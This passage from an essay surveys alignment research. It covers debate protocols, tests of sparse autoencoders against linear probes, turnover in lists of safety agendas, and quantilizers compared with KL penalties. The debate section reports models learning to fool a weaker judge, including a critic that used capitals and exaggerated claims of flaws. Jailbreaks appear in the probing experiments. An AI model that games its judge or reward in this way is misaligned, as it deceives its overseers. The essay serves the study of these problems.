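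Those three, with Brown-Cohen, have since removed some of these limits. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob can then defeat her by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a subclaim to debate further. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most do not. At least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be false, so Bob catches a lie about one time in four by picking at random. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single false subclaim would overturn the majority, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

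With five levels of splitting, Bob catches the lie in about one debate in a thousand. The judge therefore needs several thousand debates to be fairly sure, but checking every branch of the tree would mean looking at about 9.5 billion claims. The guarantee now holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for either debater whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions, as all the earlier theory did. This makes precise what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, that arguments must be small or robust, because stability is a mathematical form of robustness. Researchers still disagree about how many important arguments are stable. Li and colleagues say that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements.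 That is good advice about a scientific literature, where studies back one another up, but it is harder to follow for a large computer program, where one bad line can cause a disaster. Thorough testing can make the case for such a program less fragile.

### Debates between language models

Meanwhile, experimenters tested whether debate helps a judge at all. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly help judges answer questions about a text. In 2023, debates between skilled people did help, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In 2024, one group found that debate between language models helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not seen, and another found a less consistent benefit when the debaters did not have that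 advantage. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters made judges more accurate, a gain that an attempt in 2023 had failed to find.

All of those models are now far out of date, and the work of 2026 is closer to how developers would use debate. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers had the correct answers but withheld them from the judge. When the model trained alone, it learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. When a second copy criticised each solution, accuracy rose and stayed up. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 without, compared with 77.3 for training on the correct answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the small gain at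 the peak, because developers who lack the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to fool the judge as well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's own post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic wrote in bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Without a length limit on its criticisms, accuracy collapsed. The team capped them at 150 words, which may also have excluded some good objections, and plans to look for better remedies.

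Results also depend on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate did better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This may help explain why *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reach such different conclusions about AI judges. Ability may not be enough, though. At the London Alignment Workshop 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris of the AI Security Institute reported that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases.

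These experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, which need to be long. Kenton and colleagues' debates had two or three turns. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026, Irving said that today's models become less accurate after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning. He also said that there was still no good solution to the problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built a working version of prover-estimator debate and reported that its incentives went wrong in practice, although they had matched the rewards carefully to the theory. Debate has therefore become useful for short arguments, but no one has shown that it works for the long ones that worried Barnes and Christiano.

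### Was the pause a mistake?

Ought abandoned its experiments, but work on debate is better described as paused. Barnes and Christiano gave up one way of studying it and recommended others, and researchers later used both. Amplification came closer to being abandoned. It continues mainly as part of broader programmes. For example, Resolution, the nonprofit Irving helped to found, lists it beside debate.

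Stopping the human debates was reasonable given what people knew in 2020. The debates had already exposed the problem, and more of them would mostly have shown it again. Experiments with language models had to wait, since even GPT-4 was not a good enough debater to help judges in 2023. It was still worth running one inexpensive experiment, giving the misleading physics arguments to experts who had not seen them and counting how many found the flaw.

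The case for pausing the theory is weaker. The 2025 proof relies on a concept that was still very new in December 2020, so it was a lot to expect at the time. But the simpler 2026 protocol relies on a measure of sensitivity published by 2016, and Barnes and Christiano had already described in words the kind of argument the protocol applies to. Blaming them for missing the connection would be hindsight, since specialists took years to find it. However, they had named theory as one of the best ways forward, and adding one or two complexity theorists would have taken few resources compared with the engineering that occupied most of their colleagues. To that extent, the field probably let the agenda go too early.

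## Sparse autoencoders and the test against simple baselines

For debate, nobody ran the inexpensive experiment that might have shown how often experts miss a planted flaw. Interpretability researchers did run a simple test of their most popular method. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than a much older and simpler technique, and it made SAE research a lower priority. This is the closest an experiment has come to ending an alignment agenda, but other laboratories saw the same results and continued their SAE research.

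### More features than neurons

Interpretability researchers first tried to understand networks one neuron at a time. Some neurons had an obvious function, but others responded to things that seemed unrelated. Nick Cammarata, who took part in this early work, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature is a pattern of activity across several neurons.

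Suppose a network has two neurons and three features. Feature A is the pattern (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, they point 120 degrees apart. To measure how strongly a feature is present, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adds the results. When only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which a threshold can turn into zero. When A and B are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each. The scheme therefore works well if features are seldom present together. But the first neuron takes part in all three features, so someone who studied it alone would find three unrelated things affecting it.

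Anthropic researchers Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in the small language model they studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI that year found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

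### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to recover the separate features. Let x be the list of a model's activations at one layer. The SAE turns x into a longer list h, and then uses h to rebuild x as closely as it can:

- h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
- x̂ = W₂h + b₂

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The entries of h are called latents. An SAE for Google's small model Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 latents for 2,304 activations. Training adjusts the SAE to make the following loss small on average:

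L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents multiplied by a constant λ, so the loss is lowest when the SAE rebuilds x from only a few active latents. Each column of W₂ is then an estimate of the pattern for one feature. People or language models label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. Early SAEs had latents for DNA sequences and legal terms.

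The penalty also distorts the result. If one feature is present with strength a, and the SAE has learned exactly the right pattern for it, the loss is (a − h)² + λh, which is smallest when h = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the feature by λ/2, and misses it if a is below λ/2. Several later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents directly.

A harder problem was that nobody had a list of a language model's true features to compare with the latents. Researchers relied on indirect measures, such as how well an SAE rebuilt the activations, which could make an SAE look better than it was. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually damaged the model so much that it predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing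 power. SAEs were still popular. In a progress update from that period, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic properties.

### Google DeepMind's test

By March 2025, members of the same team had tested whether SAEs were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious tasks, such as detecting deception, they should already help with something simpler. They chose to test SAEs on recognising harmful requests, even when users disguise them in unfamiliar ways.

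Their baseline was a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies a prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples. An SAE probe works the same way but uses only a few latents. The team expected linear probes to do well on familiar kinds of prompt and SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, whereas a few meaningful latents ought to capture the harm itself.

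The team used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model ignore its safety training, for instance by asking it to play a character. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to count the words in it. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that had not appeared in training.

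The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Smith and colleagues found that the linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. With about twenty latents, an SAE probe was almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

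The SAEs had also lost information. The team's linear probe scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts when trained on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations. At the lower score, a probe puts about one pair of prompts in twenty in the wrong order, instead of about one in a thousand.

The team acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. One SAE latent had revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting question marks. The team removed clues like this before the final comparison, which helped the linear probes too. As Duhem would have expected, the failure also had several possible causes. The SAEs might have missed a concept that the model has, or the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

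The team also had other reasons to change direction. Other groups had reported poor results when they used SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model or to steer its behaviour, and most of the successes were in narrow or contrived settings. Smith and colleagues thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should have been easier to find tasks where SAEs beat other methods. They suggested that the field had over-invested in SAEs. The team moved to other subjects, including models deliberately made deceptive, but kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to the research if there was progress on their main flaws. Outsiders could learn much more from this than from MIRI's 2020 announcement, because they could repeat the test and knew what might change the team's mind.

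### Gains that disappeared

In a parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) covered many more tasks. They collected 113 datasets for tasks such as spotting front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for an advantage from sparse autoencoders where a good set of concepts ought to help most: with few training examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data.

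The researchers imagined a practitioner who already has five standard methods and adds SAE probes. For each task, the practitioner chooses the method that does best on a validation set and then applies it to new data. When training data were plentiful and balanced, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without SAEs. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in the harder conditions either. In one task, the probe had to recognise the phrase "living room". The best latent scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it mostly responded to the English words rather than the concept.

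*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how several promising results disappeared when Kantamneni and Engels improved the comparison. SAEs at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but the researchers had chosen between methods by test score, which makes any additional method look useful. If two equally good methods each have a test score with a random error of two points (one standard deviation), the higher score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. When the researchers chose by validation score instead, they could no longer tell reliably which method was better.

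SAE probes also did better when they combined evidence across a whole prompt instead of using only its last token (a word or part of a word). Their win rate rose from 2.2 per cent of datasets to 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes in that comparison still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline use the whole prompt too, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

SAEs also helped to find faults in datasets. In one dataset of human and AI texts, a latent for punctuation showed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers later found the same clue with an ordinary probe, by running it over a large body of other text and seeing where it responded most strongly. SAEs kept some advantage in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, many of which were mislabelled. On those, a single latent was right far more often than an ordinary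 probe, probably because the probe had learned from the wrong labels and the SAE had learned the latent without using labels.

Kantamneni and Engels had wanted SAEs to beat the baselines, which makes their negative result more credible. But their result was not fully independent of Google DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies.

The study also compared eight SAE designs, seven of which had appeared between April and December 2024. Newer designs reconstructed activations better, but any improvement in probing was too small to be statistically significant. In Lakatos's terms, researchers had kept adjusting the protective belt, and the benefits appeared mainly in measures they had chosen for SAEs.

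### Baselines with random parts

Later work cast doubt on those measures too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon reacting to pictures of people.

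In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two set-ups, where some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can evidently rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the features behind them.

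They then trained SAEs on real language models but kept some of each SAE's weights at or near random starting values. These baselines scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs:

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Baselines with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise editing of the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

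The baselines could still learn a good deal, so the comparison does not show that SAEs learn nothing. In the least restrictive baseline, each latent's pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. A pattern can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature the SAE finds useful, whereas two random patterns across 2,304 activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that the usual measures cannot show whether an SAE has found meaningful features.

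A high interpretability score does not guarantee usefulness either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and compared how interpretable their latents were with how well researchers could use them to steer a model. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. Once Wang and colleagues selected the latents most effective for steering, the correlation vanished.

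### What the tests left out

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs to remove unwanted associations from classifiers, made the strongest reply to Google DeepMind. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent clear, might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. On this view, the test measured whether a classifier does better when it relies on a few sensible concepts. A negative result would then count against interpretability in general, at least for this task, rather than against SAEs in particular.

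In the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a reader explained how even an ideal SAE could lose to a simple baseline. A task might depend on a concept that the model does not represent at the chosen layer, or on a mixture of many simple features. A linear probe can combine hundreds of weak clues, but an SAE probe limited to sixteen latents cannot. The reader thought the results were weak evidence about how well SAEs serve their main purpose, discovering how a model works when nobody knows what to look for.

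Both studies leave out discovery. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already suspect that a model represents, say, harmful intent before training a probe to detect it. An SAE needs no labels, and its latents may point researchers to concepts they had not thought to look for. Smith and colleagues accepted this and still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. But they said they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE would beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

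This admission makes the failed prediction weaker evidence against SAEs, but the result still counts, because the team had chosen the task thinking SAEs might have an edge there. If researchers may decide after each failure that the task was unsuitable, no result can count against SAEs. The defence is better when researchers name another task in advance, as Marks did. In one of his examples, a system that guesses people's professions from their biographies has learned to rely on gender. An SAE can help to remove the gender information even if nobody has labelled data that separate gender from profession. Marks acknowledged that this task was easier than he had thought, since simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well. He still expected harder cases in which nothing so simple would work.

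Marks also conceded that some people had good reason to be disappointed. Many had hoped to list everything a model represents and check that none of it was dangerous, a plan known as enumerative safety. This plan requires an almost complete and accurate list, and SAEs were nowhere near providing one. The results mattered less to Marks, who had treated SAEs as a convenient way to group a model's activations.

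### Useful today or understood completely

This disagreement was part of a wider one about the aims of interpretability. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reported that Nanda had come to think the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. One of its examples was research on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being evaluated. Simple steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations, had worked better there than more complex methods.

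Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and finding a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for that problem on today's models. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probing, and to develop new ones only when those fail. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people were working on this kind of research.

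Leo Gao, the first author of a 2024 paper on SAEs for GPT-4, is among those who still defend full reverse engineering. Gao had long accepted that SAEs had serious defects. Replying to Bushnaq in 2024, Gao agreed that researchers should report how much of a model's performance an SAE destroys, and proposed also measuring how well people can state the necessary and sufficient conditions for each latent to become active. An SAE would be an improvement if it did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. These measures let defenders of full reverse engineering track progress before they can show any practical use. Together they are also a stricter standard than the interpretability scores on which partly random SAEs did well.

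*The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes pure interpretability as a slow bet that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. It objects that the pragmatic programme keeps the field's tools but judges them by a chosen measure of usefulness. Shaw similarly objected to all criteria for judging whether research is promising, because they rely on current standards that successful research may change.

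The two sides differ mainly over whether partial understanding brings partial benefits. Marks, although he defends SAEs, thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, even a vague and approximate version should be useful already. This seems right for finding faults in a dataset, where each discovery helps on its own. It is less convincing for checking that a model has no hidden dangerous goal, because an explanation of 90 per cent of the model could leave out the part that matters. For that purpose, full reverse engineering resembles the agenda with six years of groundwork in the stopping model. It could be worth pursuing even though it would fail every proxy task until late in the work, but only if enough time remains to finish.

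The pragmatists also assume that simple methods will keep working on future models. Today's models may be unusually easy to study with such methods. In the discussion with Marks, a member of the Google DeepMind team said that this might not last, and gave that as a reason to keep working on interpretability. Proxy tasks on which simple methods always do best would not prepare researchers for models on which those methods fail.

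### Back to single neurons

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to question whether the field needed SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of units as an SAE's latents. They used this to trace which neurons produce a particular behaviour.

In October 2026, Cammarata, then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a group of connections in an image model through which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no second published example.

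Cammarata also retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles and estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job. Many of the apparently unrelated jobs develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

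As Cammarata says, the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. Some of the measurements in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), are easier to check. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they examined in a newer Qwen model, and this raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, although random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

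Critics soon tested whether the result holds for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token if its prediction error may rise by the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a complete account of how a large model chooses one word could still be far too long for a person to read.

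*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, offers a reason why neurons had looked so confusing. Shone and Dunlap point out that most earlier researchers had studied what activates a neuron, and they instead studied what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron becomes active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This result also depends on how people count concepts, since two men called John could be one concept or two. Sharkey's point that the field has no satisfactory definition of a feature therefore applies to neurons as much as to SAEs.

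Shone and Dunlap also gave neurons a test much like the one SAEs had failed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than probes trained on labelled examples, so the return to neurons does not reverse Google DeepMind's result. But unlike SAEs, neurons need no extra training and lose no information, because they are part of the model.

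### Why other laboratories carried on

Moving most interpretability work away from neurons was reasonable in 2023, because people could make sense of very few of them and the AI agents that now write and test descriptions of neurons did not yet exist. In a limited sense, though, the field abandoned neurons too early, because it accepted a general theory based on very few examples from image models. The image model in question dated from 2014, and newer ones were available by 2019. Looking for a second example in those would have taken little effort, and a negative result would have been a good reason to keep more people working on neurons. A few people did continue, which partly explains why the revival could happen so quickly.

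With SAEs, researchers made the opposite mistake and ran a fair practical test too late. Linear probes were already a standard tool, and Bushnaq's warning about lost performance was public by July 2024. Researchers still published seven new designs that year, while Kantamneni and colleagues found only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. A comparison with linear probes in the summer of 2024 might have saved many people several months. Google DeepMind acted quickly once it had the results, and its decision to reduce the work without ending it fits the evidence well.

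Other laboratories could accept all of the test's results and still reasonably continue working on SAEs. Google DeepMind had decided how to use its own staff, given the other projects they could work on, and had not claimed that SAEs were useless. The test told a group little about whether it could use SAEs to discover unexpected features or trace how a model reaches an answer. Anthropic later developed related tools for tracing computations, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe its newer work on the Jacobian lens, a method for reading concepts from a model's activations without an SAE. University researchers also kept training SAEs, partly to find out what was wrong with them.

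The test might have carried more weight outside Google DeepMind if its designers had first asked people like Marks which tasks an SAE should beat the baselines on. Instead, the team chose the task itself and published its reasons together with the results. Marks could then object to the choice, and nobody could tell how much weight he would have given a success. Supporters of SAEs would have found a failure much harder to dismiss if both sides had agreed on the task beforehand.

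## Alignment ideas that faded without an announcement

Google DeepMind published its reasons for turning away from SAEs, and MIRI at least announced that it was giving up on its 2017 research. Most alignment ideas fade, as Meehl saw theories fade in psychology, without an explanation or announcement from their supporters. It can be hard even to tell which ones researchers have abandoned.

In 2023, Gavin, of the consultancy Arb Research, complained that existing maps of alignment research were mostly too old to use, and that researchers had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why", or of which ideas were old ones with new names. When Gavin entered the field five years earlier, people had warned that it was pre-paradigmatic. Since then the live agendas had changed completely, apart from a few themes too vague to count as agendas.

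### Comparing three lists

Gavin's answer was a "shallow review", a list of every technical agenda that Gavin had heard of and that at least one person had worked on recently. Most entries included a one-sentence summary, some names, recent publications, known criticisms and a guess at the number of full-time researchers. The list left out secret work and much academic research that its authors did not describe as alignment. Gavin expected it to contain more than ten errors and asked readers to point them out.

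Later editions started from the earlier lists. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) is based on about an hour of work per entry. It moved agendas with no public output that year into a separate section and put those known to be inactive in a "Graveyard". Comparing the editions therefore gives a rough count of the agendas that disappeared.

Leaving aside entries that the compilers merged, about eleven of the 54 entries with a summary in the 2023 list have no entry of their own among the active agendas of 2024. If a fifth of the list disappeared every year, about a third would remain after five years. The complete turnover that Gavin described would require faster losses or a good deal of renaming.

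Some of the eleven agendas seemed to fade because they were renamed. One was Anthropic's plan to make models reason in plain English and to use that reasoning for oversight. In 2024 the compilers listed it among the agendas without public output. A year later, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* listed 17 publications under "chain of thought monitoring", which means supervising models through their written reasoning. Similarly, "safety scaffolds", which surround a model with detectors and filters, came back as "safeguards".

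Other missing entries were very small projects. One researcher, with $33,200 in funding, had been studying AI systems whose predictions influence what they predict. Another, with $86,000, was studying whether a particular kind of model learns to do reinforcement learning on its own. A small group working on the "sharp left turn", the fear that an AI system's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment, had already announced its end in a published post-mortem.

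An idea can be hard to follow from one edition of the list to the next, as with shard theory, which describes an agent's goals as a collection of separate influences that form during training. The 2024 edition has an entry for the theory's "descendents", including gradient routing, a method of confining what a network learns to chosen parts of the network. The 2025 edition has no heading for shard theory and lists gradient routing under the removal of dangerous capabilities. The work continued after the theory's name disappeared from the list, but readers cannot tell from a paper on gradient routing whether its authors still believe the theory.

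The Graveyard of 2024 lists more organisations than ideas, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI's agent foundations team. It also lists the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had planned to build an automated alignment researcher. A reader asked whether the team had ended along with the name. One of the compilers thought that related work was continuing at OpenAI, and the two agreed that others in the field were still pursuing the agenda.

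### How much a missing entry proves

Some omissions are mistakes. Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts, was on the 2023 list but not the next one, although he was still working on the same agenda. The compilers restored his entry after he commented.

For the 2025 edition, the compilers checked with people from most of the agendas they were about to list as inactive. They also warned that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong negative evidence. Comparisons with earlier years became harder because the compilers grouped work more by type of solution than by the people leading it. They also searched more widely and collected about 800 links, up from 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. A longer list of publications under a heading therefore does not prove that more people were working on it. A reader from one organisation reported that the three titles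 listed for it were invented, though the links were correct.

Even with a perfect list of publications, it would be easier to tell whether work has stopped on a large agenda than on a small one. Suppose that each researcher publishes once a year on average, at random times. An agenda with one active researcher then has a 37 per cent chance (exp(−1)) of producing no publications in a given year. With ten researchers, the chance is about 1 in 22,000 (exp(−10)). A year without publications is therefore strong evidence that a group of ten has stopped publishing, but very weak evidence that a lone researcher has stopped. It doesn't show why the group stopped publishing. The group may have found a fatal flaw, run out of money, moved to more exciting work or, like MIRI in 2018, decided to keep its results private.

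A list of active agendas also omits those that faded before its first edition. None of the three editions has a heading for impact measures, which had attracted a good deal of attention only a few years earlier.

### Asking the researchers

One way to find older ideas is to ask people who remember them. Someone did this in an online discussion and suggested six that the field had more or less abandoned: impact measures, quantilizers, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, microscope AI, STEM AI and market making. The first person to reply asked whether the questioner meant that the field had been right to abandon them. The questioner meant only that the field seemed to have abandoned them.

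People disagreed about whether market making had been abandoned. The method trains one model to predict what a person will end up believing and another to find arguments that change the prediction. One participant said it was no more abandoned than amplification or debate, since all such methods are hard to get working. The person who raised the question had already admitted that market making was only ever a single post, so it is doubtful there was an agenda to abandon.

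Microscope AI is a plan to train a powerful model and then learn from the knowledge inside it, instead of letting it act. It had two defenders. One expected laboratories to return to the plan once they thought their next training run might be dangerous, and had similar but weaker hopes for STEM AI, a model with knowledge of science and engineering but little knowledge of people. The other argued that microscope AI is already happening because language models write code and formal proofs. That argument is weak because proofs are outputs, and microscope AI means extracting knowledge from a model's internal workings. The 2025 edition lists a better example under reverse engineering, in which researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to human players. This is microscope AI under another name, though applied to a system limited to a board game.

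Only cooperative inverse reinforcement learning got a clear confirmation, from someone who thought it was basically the right idea. Nobody mentioned impact measures again. These replies came from a few volunteers rather than a survey, and people who still care about an idea are more likely to reply. The participants also answered different questions, some judging whether anyone still worked on an idea and others whether it deserved to come back.

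In the most surprising reply, one participant said that AI developers had accidentally adopted quantilizers, in a more elegant form, as part of the ordinary training of language models. This claim can be tested mathematically.

### Quantilizers and the divergence penalty

A system that searches for the highest-scoring action tends to find actions whose scores are mistaken. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a milder alternative. It starts from a trusted distribution π₀ over plans, such as those a competent person might come up with, and ranks the plans by estimated value. It then picks a plan at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, in proportion to π₀.

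Under this rule, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If c(a) is the harm that plan a would do, and c is never negative, then:

E_π[c] = Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q)·c(a) = E_π₀[c]/q

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If a person would choose a disastrous plan once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose one at most once in ten thousand times. The method's main attraction is that its designers do not need to know which plans are disastrous.

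A quantilizer can do no better than the best plans people might have produced anyway. Its safety guarantee also weakens quickly if it quantilizes one step at a time. With q = 0.5 at each of twenty steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as it would be if people were choosing. To keep the guarantee, the quantilizer has to choose among whole plans.

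Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalise the model for moving away from a base model, here also called π₀. If r(a) is the reward for answer a, they maximise:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀ on average, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy follows in a few steps:

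- Let π*(a) = π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
- Rearranging gives r(a) = β·ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β·ln Z.
- Putting this into the objective turns it into β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).
- A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*.

The optimum is π ∝ π₀·exp(r/β), which resembles a quantilizer. Both methods shift probability from a trusted distribution towards actions that score well, and neither can choose an action that has zero probability under π₀. But a quantilizer multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q, whatever its score, while under the penalty the multiplier grows exponentially with the reward.

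Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer one time in a million. A flaw in the reward gives this answer a score of 1, while all other answers score 0.5. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, so the model now gives it 2.2 per cent of the time. But the trained model's divergence from the base model is only 0.19. A quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/q), so one with the same divergence would have q = 0.82 and would give the harmful answer at most 1.2 times in a million.

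Limiting divergence also limits how likely the harmful answer can become, but at a divergence of 0.19 that limit is the same 2.2 per cent. The participant was therefore right about the resemblance but wrong about what matters most for safety, because the penalty controls the average change, which can stay small while a rare disaster becomes thousands of times more likely.

Best-of-n sampling, another common technique, is closer to the quantilizer. The developer draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is drawn, so the probability of choosing it is at most n times its probability under the model, or n·π₀(a). This is the quantilizer's guarantee with n in place of 1/q. Developers mostly use the technique to get better answers. The model they sample from has often already been trained with reinforcement learning, and the guarantee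 is then only relative to that model.

### When the penalty fails

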